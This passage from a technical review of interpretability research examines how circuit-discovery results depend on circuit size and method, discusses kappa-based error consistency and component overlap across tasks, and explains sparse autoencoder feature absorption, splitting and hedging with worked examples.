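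At the other extreme, 2,492 circuits, a third of the total, have only ten edges. They choose the right name about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Many probably met the threshold under comprehensiveness, since removing a few important edges can greatly reduce the model's performance. Such a circuit may contain edges the model needs, but it can't do the task by itself.

Because circuit size distorts the pooled figures, Mahale also compares only circuits with the same number of edges. When the claim mentions only the layers, the flip rate in this comparison falls to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance.

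However, the 27.1% averages over very different cases. Between circuits of equal size, using the original nine claims, the rate is almost the same, at 27.5%, but it is zero at 5,000 and 10,000 edges and between 34 and 58% at every smaller size. Leaving out the ten-edge circuits and the two largest sizes leaves 2,377 circuits, with between 20 and 2,000 edges. Mahale's figures imply that analysts who kept the same number of edges within this range would still contradict each other about 46% of the time.

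The comparison with random circuits also changes when size is fixed. Over all pairs, random sets of edges had a lower flip rate than the discovered circuits, 67.7% against 73.2%. Among pairs of the same size, the discovered circuits had the lower rate, 27.5% against 42.3%. They were more stable than random sets at every size up to 200 edges. They were less stable from 500 to 2,000 edges, but random sets that large touch so many components that they can hardly produce different claims.

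These results are a problem for the proposed filing rule. If every analyst kept 10,000 edges, they would all make the same claim and it would pass at any tolerance, but we would learn almost nothing about the model from it. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss a related mistake that Hall and colleagues had named the "illusion of probability" in a 2022 survey of multiverse reports. A result that appears in many analyses can seem more likely to be true, even if it appears often only because of which analyses someone chose to include.

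### Analyses that ask different questions

Rohrer and colleagues also warn that a multiverse cannot measure uncertainty about an answer if it combines analyses of different questions. Mahale's grid combines them by including both comprehensiveness, which tests necessity, and sufficiency. In the OR gate example, the two tests correctly pick out different edges.

But Rohrer and colleagues accept mixing questions when the aim is to document what different researchers might report, which is close to Mahale's aim. A regulator who asks for a circuit without specifying the question could receive any of these answers, so the study is good evidence that such a filing would not be reproducible. It is weaker evidence that analysts who agreed on a question, a metric and an ablation would still disagree.

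The study covers one model and one task. Mahale suggests that the true flip rate across the field is at least as high, because the library lacks some defensible ablations. This doesn't follow, since the missing analyses might agree with the existing ones. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160M, with 924 searches and criteria for success set in advance, but had not published results by early December 2026.

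### Agreement, errors and kappa

The copying experiments in Pythia suggest that circuits with different edges can share one mechanism, so the circuits here might work the same way even though the written claims about them vary. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

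Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the two circuits. Suppose both are right on 95% of prompts and their errors are independent. Over 10,000 prompts, the results would be:

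| | Circuit B right | Circuit B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Circuit A wrong | 475 | 25 |

The circuits agree on 9,050 prompts, or 90.5%. This is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Two circuits this accurate must agree on at least 90% of prompts even if they never err on the same prompt, so kappa here depends entirely on how often their errors coincide.

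The same mechanism can produce unrelated errors. If someone runs the same program twice on each prompt, and each run fails at random 5% of the time, kappa is still zero. Similarly, two circuits with the same core but different minor edges could fail on different prompts, because the ablation disturbs them differently.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, take the opposite view. They introduced this use of kappa to compare image classifiers with people, and write that zero consistency implies different strategies. That inference is reasonable when errors come from the strategy, as when a classifier relies on texture and fails on line drawings, but not when they come from random failures or from the test. They also point out that high consistency doesn't prove a shared strategy, because two sorting algorithms can work differently and always give the same output. The two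 XOR algorithms that Méloux and colleagues fitted to one network are a similar case.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when accuracies differ. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as the share of answers that one copies from the other, but that a mismatch in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. The maximum is about 0.10 for a circuit with 51% accuracy and one with 95%. Mahale's pooled figure includes many such pairs, but they don't fully explain why it is low, because kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 when Mahale compared circuits of equal size.

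Another possible cause is that the circuits were tested on different prompts. Geirhos and colleagues require both systems to respond to the same items. In Mahale's grid, the seed selects the prompts, and the paper doesn't specify a common test set. If the comparison paired responses to different prompts, kappa would be close to zero regardless of how the circuits work.

Taken at face value, the low kappa rules out the strongest version of the objection, that the circuits behave identically on every prompt, but it doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. That question hardly applies to the ten-edge circuits, because their accuracy is at chance level. The largest circuits are about 95% accurate and agree on about 92% of prompts, which could happen with or without a shared mechanism. Finding out would require comparing the circuits' intermediate steps.

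### A comparison that reverses with the threshold

A size threshold can also change which of two models appears to have the simpler circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion additional tokens. One copy received ordinary training. The other also trained on inputs with small disturbances chosen to worsen its predictions, to make it robust to them. Both copies scored above 99% on the indirect object task.

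Elimadi used EAP-IG to rank the edges, tested circuits of increasing size on 200 prompts, and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness the standard model has the smaller circuit, at 85% the two models tie, and at 95% the robust model's circuit is one-eighth the size of the standard model's. Elimadi counts only subgraphs with at least 85% faithfulness as circuits. This excludes the 70% result, where the order is reversed, but the size difference still depends on the threshold.

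The standard model's circuit grows so quickly because its scores rise slowly as edges are added, from 0.87 at 1,000 edges to 0.89 at 2,000, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.91 at 8,000. A small change in the threshold or a small measurement error can therefore multiply the number of edges needed. If the 2,000-edge circuit had scored 0.01 higher, the size at the 90% threshold would have halved.

The difference at high thresholds is probably not just noise, since it appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and again with a different training corpus. On that corpus the gap at 95% was smaller, with 8,000 edges against 2,000. But Elimadi trained only one standard model per corpus and searched each model only once, so it is unclear how much circuit sizes would vary between training runs or prompt samples.

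## Circuits of different tasks that share components

The copying circuits in Pythia had different edges but behaved alike. Circuits for different tasks may instead contain the same components, but this does not necessarily mean that the model solves both tasks in the same way.

### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argued in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that circuits for different tasks can share components. They were responding to a common criticism of circuit research, that if every task has its own circuit, explaining tasks one at a time reveals little about the model as a whole. They compared the indirect object task with Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small is poor at Colored Objects, so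 they used GPT-2 Medium and first found the indirect object circuit again in that model.

The analysis kept the 2% of attention heads that mattered most for each task. Of the resulting 32 heads, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and later mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in the step between these two. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads use the repetition to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads use it to direct the mover heads to the object the question is about.

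GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly, although it always names one of the three colours. Its inhibition heads are active but attend to all the colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone is weak evidence that these heads work as they do in the indirect object circuit, because the intervention uses knowledge of which answers are wrong. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Stronger evidence is that changing the inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

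Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped less. The greater-than circuit had 18 components, nine attention heads and nine MLP blocks. The indirect object circuit shared three of those heads, and the Colored Objects circuit shared four. The lower overlap is partly an effect of the method, because the search on the other two tasks patched only attention heads and could not have found shared MLP blocks.

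The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads still had the same kind of function on both tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites the study as evidence that tasks can share components, but warns against assuming that they do in other cases.

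### Combining circuits

If circuits are reusable parts, we should be able to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a small transformer they trained on ten string-editing operations. For each operation, they learned a mask that keeps some individual activations and replaces the rest with averages. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Two random circuits that each keep 16% of the activations, a typical size here, would have an index of about 0.09.

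Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. The "repeat" circuit writes a string twice, and the "reverse" circuit writes it backwards. On the "echo" operation, which writes the string and then its last symbol again, the repeat circuit scores 6% and the reverse circuit 0%, but the merged circuit scores 78%. However, the merged circuit reverses strings correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. They suggest that merging may simply shift the activations towards an operation the model can already perform, rather than combine the two procedures.

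Overlap poorly predicted which tasks a circuit could perform. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had some of the highest overlaps, between 0.36 and 0.42. Yet the reverse circuit scored 1% on swapping and 0% on moving the first symbol to the end.

### Defining consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can share a component for either of two reasons. The tasks may use the same algorithm, or the component may be one that every task needs. To tell these apart, they compared six tasks, some of them unrelated:

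- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating Boolean expressions
- the indirect object task
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour
- the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions

They used five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each task they took 1,000 prompts and found a separate circuit for each prompt by scoring every node and keeping the top 10%. The nodes were either components (234 to 1,188 per model) or individual MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

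They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and, separately, with relevance patching (RelP). RelP is also a gradient method, but when it computes the gradient it treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear ones fitted to the current prompt, so it needs only one backward pass.

The consensus circuit for a task contains the nodes that appear in at least half of its 1,000 circuits. Consistency is the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, averaged over prompts. Suppose there are only four prompts:

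| Prompt | Circuit | Share in the consensus circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4/4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3/4 |
| 3 | A, B, D, F | 3/4 |
| 4 | A, C, G, H | 2/4 |

A, B, C and D each appear at least twice, so they form the consensus circuit, and consistency is 75%. If a node had to appear in every circuit, only A would remain, and consistency would be 25%.

Specificity compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when task $B$'s consensus circuit is set to zero, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

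$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 points. The other five drops average 55 points, so the gap is 5 points and the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the other circuits. If the other five drops averaged 20 points, the gap would be 40.

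Li and Subramani also measured necessity. This is the extra accuracy the model loses, as a share of its normal accuracy, when they remove the consensus circuit instead of a random set of components of the same size and type.

### Components against neurons

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
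| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits of different tasks had almost no overlap, except those for the two parts of ARC.

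EAP-IG and RelP also found different component circuits for the same task. The average index was only 0.23, so switching the method changed a component circuit more than switching the task did. EAP-IG favours MLP blocks more strongly than RelP and picks more components from early layers. Neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped even less, at 0.16, though still more than those of most pairs of tasks.

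Some of the contrast between component and neuron circuits comes from how much of the model each contains. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a 10% circuit contains 24 components, and EAP-IG selects MLP blocks for nearly all of them. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Removing either set also removes most of the MLP computation, and the model could perform few tasks without it. The neuron circuits in the same model average 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total, so removing a component circuit removes roughly 80 to 100 times as many neurons.

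Circuit size affects specificity. When Li and Subramani kept 30% of the neurons for each prompt instead of 10%, the gap for EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they kept 1% of the components, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

But size probably isn't the whole explanation. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up at least half of nearly every EAP-IG circuit, and the gaps are still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. In another test, Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing these smaller sets generally hurt performance on other tasks as much as on the task whose circuit contained them. The exception was addition, where removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

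The necessity scores for components are harder to trust. The random control should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but in Llama-3.2-3B the addition circuits contain all 28 blocks, which leaves none for the control. Removing the RelP circuits did little more damage than removing random sets, so less of the effect could have been specific to the task.

### Why neuron circuits vary between prompts

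A consistency of 3.9% could mean that the model uses different neurons for each prompt, or that the scores for a single prompt are noisy. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) found evidence of noise, using EAP-IG to find 1,000-edge circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits found from a single prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit found from scores averaged over the whole dataset recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset. For one prompt, the circuit found from the prompt itself failed, but circuits found from paraphrases of it worked. Averaging dilutes edges that score highly on a few prompts by accident, but Li and Subramani's method doesn't get this benefit because it selects each prompt's circuit before combining across prompts.

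The cutoff could also lower consistency. Keeping 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B means keeping about 24,000 for each prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. If the tasks here are similar, most of the 24,000 neurons would have small scores, and their order could easily change from prompt to prompt. When Li and Subramani kept only 1% of the neurons, consistency was still much lower for neurons than for components, but 1% is about 2,400 neurons, which is well above 200.

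The neurons that recur across circuits usually matter for accuracy. They make up a small part of each prompt's circuit, but removing them lowers the models' accuracy by about half, beyond the loss from removing a random set of neurons. The neuron circuits may therefore have a stable core, along with a large remainder that varies.

### Components shared by all six tasks

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and three are attention heads. To see what the heads do, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attends from the last token:

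| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% | Attends mostly to the start token on every task |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% | Within the body, favours answer labels on multiple-choice tasks |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% | Attends to digits in addition, names in the indirect object task |

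The head in layer 4 is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token with little content. The other two attend to the relevant words in very different prompts, which suggests a general-purpose role. Attention patterns alone don't show what the heads do with the information. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the overlap.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

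Features might seem the natural middle ground, since each is supposed to stand for one concept. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs and EAP-IG. (A later section explains how to build circuits from features.)

| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | At least 91% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Mean specificity gap (share of normal accuracy) | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

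Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. On the other five tasks, consistency averaged about 10.5% for neurons and 12.6% for features. Dictionaries with four times as many features did not improve consistency on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

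Results on the indirect object task help explain why finer units vary. The consensus circuit had 256 features, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top 10% of features for each prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts, as one would expect if different names have different features. A circuit's features can therefore differ between prompts even if the model follows the same steps every time.

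The SAEs are an imperfect test of features in general. They leave up to 53% of the variance in a layer unexplained, and removing features in the experiment doesn't change that unexplained part, so it may still contain some task information.

The results also bear on the choice between neurons and features. Li and Subramani used neurons in their main experiments partly because Arora and colleagues had found neuron circuits as small and faithful as SAE circuits. That result depends on measuring the neurons inside an MLP block. Circuits drawn from the block's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed, were about 100 times larger. Using neurons also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error and the need to train one. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits for similar specificity. Much of that difference results from the selection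 method, which applied the 10% cutoff only to features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

### Reasons for the overlap

The simplest explanation for the shared components is that they do work every task needs, such as turning tokens into a usable form. This fits the training history of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. Its component circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens of training, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still close to chance. If a circuit recurs on every prompt before the model can do the task, it is unlikely to be a procedure for that task.

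Superposition could also produce the overlap. If two tasks use different concepts represented in the same MLP block, both component circuits would include that block. The specificity of the neuron circuits supports this explanation, although removing a neuron circuit also removes much less of the model.

Li and Subramani also raise the more favourable possibility that models learn operations that serve many tasks, and that this helps them generalise. The overlap would then be worth studying, and it would be a mistake to expect every task to have its own circuit. These explanations could all be true, and determining which of them hold would require finding out what the shared MLP blocks compute on each task.

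The overlap in damage could also have been an artefact of zero ablation. Zeroing an MLP block also removes its average output, which could hurt every task equally. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiment with mean ablation, using averages over the corrupted prompts of the task they were testing:

| Specificity gap (points) | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
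| Components, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For components, the accuracy drops from ablating with zeros and with averages had a correlation of 0.97 under each search method. This is good evidence that the choice of zeros did not create the pattern. It isn't evidence about the size of the circuits, because replacing most of a model's MLP blocks with averages is also a drastic change.

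Individual components can still be specific to a task. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied only attention heads. They set random groups of heads to zero, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. In Llama and Qwen models, removing as few as five heads lowered scores on benchmarks for one ability, such as mathematics, by up to 60%, while leaving other abilities largely intact. They also found "universal heads" whose removal damaged many abilities.

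The two results are fairly consistent. Bair and colleagues left out MLP blocks, which dominate the shared core, and looked for a handful of heads instead of a tenth of the model. The heads they found are also not circuits in the usual sense. When they kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so the heads are necessary but not sufficient.

The findings of Merullo and colleagues also partly hold up. Their 78% overlap counts only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks cannot explain it. Their intervention also tested a specific prediction about how the shared heads interact. Without that test, the overlap would be much weaker evidence for a shared algorithm. The shared blocks are a practical problem for anyone editing a model, whatever the explanation for them, because changing one to alter a single behaviour may affect others.

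### Graded circuits

Li and Subramani end by asking whether a circuit should be a "soft" or "fuzzy" set that varies between inputs. They don't work out a definition, but one option is to score each component by the share of prompts on which it appears. In the four-prompt example above, A would score 1, B and C 0.75, D 0.5, and the rest 0.25, so there would be no need to choose a cutoff that includes or excludes D.

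The "soft circuits" that Sun compared score each edge by its average effect instead of its frequency. The two measures can rank edges differently, because an edge with a small effect on every prompt would have a high frequency and a low average effect, while an edge that is crucial on a few prompts could have the reverse.

Neither grade shows why a component varies. A value of 0.5 could mean that the model needs D for one order of the names and never for the other, or that D's score is close to the cutoff on every prompt. Only the first would be a fact about how the model works. Telling them apart requires reliable circuits for individual prompts. Wu and Barez developed a method for finding circuits for individual prompts by sampling several candidates. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered an average of about 60% of its performance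 on each question.

Grading components also doesn't settle disagreements between methods. Even before any cutoff, EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Testing whether a graded circuit is sufficient still requires deciding what to ablate. Researchers could set a threshold, which brings the boundary back, or ablate each component partially according to its grade, which would add another choice to those that already affect faithfulness scores.

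## First-letter features that fail to fire

In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features varied between prompts almost as much as neuron circuits did. One possible reason is that a feature doesn't always fire when its concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seem to mean "starts with S" but don't fire on some words that start with S. They use the term absorption for these cases, in which a feature for the particular word fires instead and also supplies the first-letter information.

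### Why training favours absorption

Absorption can arise when one concept is present whenever another is. The word "snake" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "snake" is the child. Suppose the model adds a direction $p$ to its activation for the parent and a direction $c$ for the child. Ignoring everything else the model represents, the activation is then $p + c$ at "snake" and $p$ at any other S word.

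An SAE can reconstruct these activations with two features in two ways. It can keep the concepts separate, so that one feature writes $p$ on every S word and the other adds $c$ on "snake". Or the first feature can stay silent on "snake" while the second writes $p + c$ by itself. Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second needs fewer active features. Take 100 S words, of which 20 are "snake":

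| Words | Active features if separate | Active features if absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × "snake" | "starts with S" and "snake" | "snake" |
| 80 × other S words | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Total activations | 120 | 100 |

Since SAE training rewards sparsity and the reconstruction is equally good, it favours absorption.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption $\delta$, from 0 (separate) to 1 (full absorption). They assume that $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The "starts with S" feature reads along $p - \delta c$ and writes $p$, while the "snake" feature reads along $c$ and writes $c + \delta p$. On "snake", the first fires at strength $1 - \delta$ and the second at strength 1, so the reconstruction is

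$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

and $\delta$ cancels out. If a share $q$ of inputs contains both concepts and a share $r$ contains only the parent, the average sum of the activations is

$$q\,(2 - \delta) + r$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the example, $q = 0.2$ and $r = 0.8$, so it falls from 1.2 to 1.0 per word.

In the proof, the direction that the "snake" feature writes can be longer than 1, but researchers usually fix these directions at length 1. This constraint reduces the advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The "snake" feature then has to fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to write $p + c$, so the activations over the 100 words add up to about 108 instead of 100, which is still less than 120.

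Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only solutions within one family, so it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. But training does produce absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. The same happened in an SAE that limits the number of active features instead of penalising activations, because absorption leaves room under the limit for another feature.

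The four directions in this data were perpendicular, so absorption doesn't require superposition. The way the SAE is trained can cause it even if the model stores the concepts without overlap.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the parent concept varied slightly, its feature still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00. The feature did not fire if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption can occur even when the child doesn't always imply the parent. In a case where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

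*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a second sense, for cases where several child concepts share one parent feature and have no features of their own.

### The spelling experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a task whose answers are easy to check. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the model has to complete "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the residual stream at "dog" and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. A linear probe is a classifier that uses one direction in the activations to separate, for example, S words from all others. They used the probes as the ground truth for whether an activation contains the first letter.

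For each letter, they then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the feature whose reading direction best matched the probe. One or two features usually stood out, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. When L0, the average number of features active on a token, was low, the letter features rarely fired on words that began with other letters, but they missed many that began with their own. At high L0, they fired on most of the correct words but also on many incorrect ones.

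The main example comes from layer 3, in a dictionary of about 16,000 features with an L0 of 59. One feature seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, and 1 is perfect.) This feature doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A feature that responds to variants of "short" fires instead.

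The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the other feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active feature and measured the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Ablating the "short" feature lowered this score by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When they excluded the feature's component along the probe direction and ablated only the rest, there was no significant effect.

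The last step tests whether the model has a separate way of spelling "short" that doesn't use the general S direction. The result is good evidence against that, at least for this word.

To measure how common absorption is, they used an automatic procedure:

1. Find the feature for a letter. Add another feature if the two together classify words clearly better, with a gain of more than 0.03 in F1, and repeat.
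2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each feature on those words. Count a word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

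Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate rose with width and sparsity, and Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. Both trends fit the explanation above, since a wider dictionary has more room for features that represent single words, and a sparser one benefits more from keeping the general feature inactive. The rate also varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

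The exact rates are less certain than the trends. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, although they report that a range of values works about equally well. They think their rates are underestimates, because the procedure misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent's direction. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the procedure counts a word wrongly.

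The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved information about the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating features at the word itself has little effect. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in later layers, and they suggest measuring how much of the probe direction each feature contributes instead of ablating it. This measurement would work at any layer but wouldn't show that the model uses the contribution.

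### Ablating an absorbed concept

Suppose an analyst ablates the "starts with S" feature to test whether a model uses the first letter of "snake". Under absorption, that feature's activation on "snake" is already zero, so the ablation changes nothing. The analyst might conclude that the model doesn't use first-letter information there, when the "snake" feature is supplying it.

Ablating the "snake" feature leads to the opposite problem. It removes $p + c$, which contains both the first letter and the identity of the word. If the model then misspells the word, the cause could be the loss of either concept. Chanin and colleagues could separate the two for "short" only because they already had a probe for the first letter. Someone using an SAE to discover unknown concepts wouldn't have one. (A later section analyses the ablation of mixed features more generally.)

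Averaging over many words can hide the problem. In the earlier example, if removing the first letter would lower the score by 5 on every S word, ablating the "starts with S" feature would lower it by 5 on 80 words and by 0 on the 20 absorbed ones. The average drop would be 4, which looks slightly weaker than the true effect.

Chanin and colleagues saw a similarly uneven result when they tried to change the model's answer by turning off the feature for the correct letter and turning on the feature for a random one. In the best SAEs, the edit often worked, but it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect for others. Absorption would explain the unaffected words, although differences in how the model handles them could too. Edits also worked better with the narrower dictionaries, which have lower absorption rates.

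Absorption could also make circuits less consistent. A circuit for spelling "short" would contain the "short" feature, while a circuit for another S word might contain "starts with S", even if the model spelled both words the same way. Li and Subramani did not test for absorption, but it may partly explain why their feature circuits varied so much.

### Splitting one concept into many features

Absorption is a form of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary uses several features for a concept that a smaller dictionary would represent with one. Splitting can be harmless. In one layer-0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and an analyst can ablate them together to remove the whole concept.

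Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a less convenient split in the indirect object task. They trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small, including the queries of a name mover head in layer 10. These queries encode whether the correct name comes first or second. The same distinction separated Franco and colleagues' circuits into two groups.

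The attribute has only two values, so two features would be enough, but the SAEs repeatedly used ten or more. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with the same name order, the sets barely overlapped, and none had a clear meaning. An analyst who ablated one feature would affect only the few prompts on which it fires, and might conclude that the head makes little use of name order.

Chance in training doesn't fully explain the split. When Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training prompts, they found similar features more often than chance would produce. They also built an artificial dataset from two overlapping clouds of points, for which an ideal dictionary would have one feature per cloud. A dictionary with many random features had a lower training loss than the ideal one, even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues report that the random dictionary had 1,000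 features and a lower loss at every sparsity penalty up to about 7. Splitting can therefore lower the training loss even when the data contain no finer concepts.

Two features can represent name order in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary separate from their SAEs by averaging the activations of all prompts with the same name order and subtracting the overall average. They did the same for each name. They could then change any of these attributes by swapping one feature for another, and the model gave the intended answer more than 80% of the time. Edits with their SAEs required changing more features, often 32 or more for SAEs trained on general web text.

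Name order may not be part of the most concise description of the activations, so Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that the SAEs failed. The ten features could also have different roles that nobody has recognised. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests this.

The SAEs mostly missed one concept in the same queries. Ablating either the indirect object's name or the subject's name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both affect the model's output. But the SAEs found many clear features for the indirect object and few for the subject, whose directions are slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues artificially weakened the indirect object directions, the SAEs found more features for the subject. They call this effect occlusion.

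### Why narrow dictionaries merge concepts

A smaller dictionary has less room for splitting and absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it creates a different problem. If an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes some of one concept into the feature for the other. The paper calls this hedging. Unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction term of the loss.

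Return to the 100 S words, 20 of them "snake", but suppose the SAE has only one feature. If the feature reads and writes along $p$, it reconstructs the 80 other words perfectly and misses $c$ on each "snake". That is a squared error of 1 per "snake", or 20 in total. If its direction tilts towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$, the total squared error becomes

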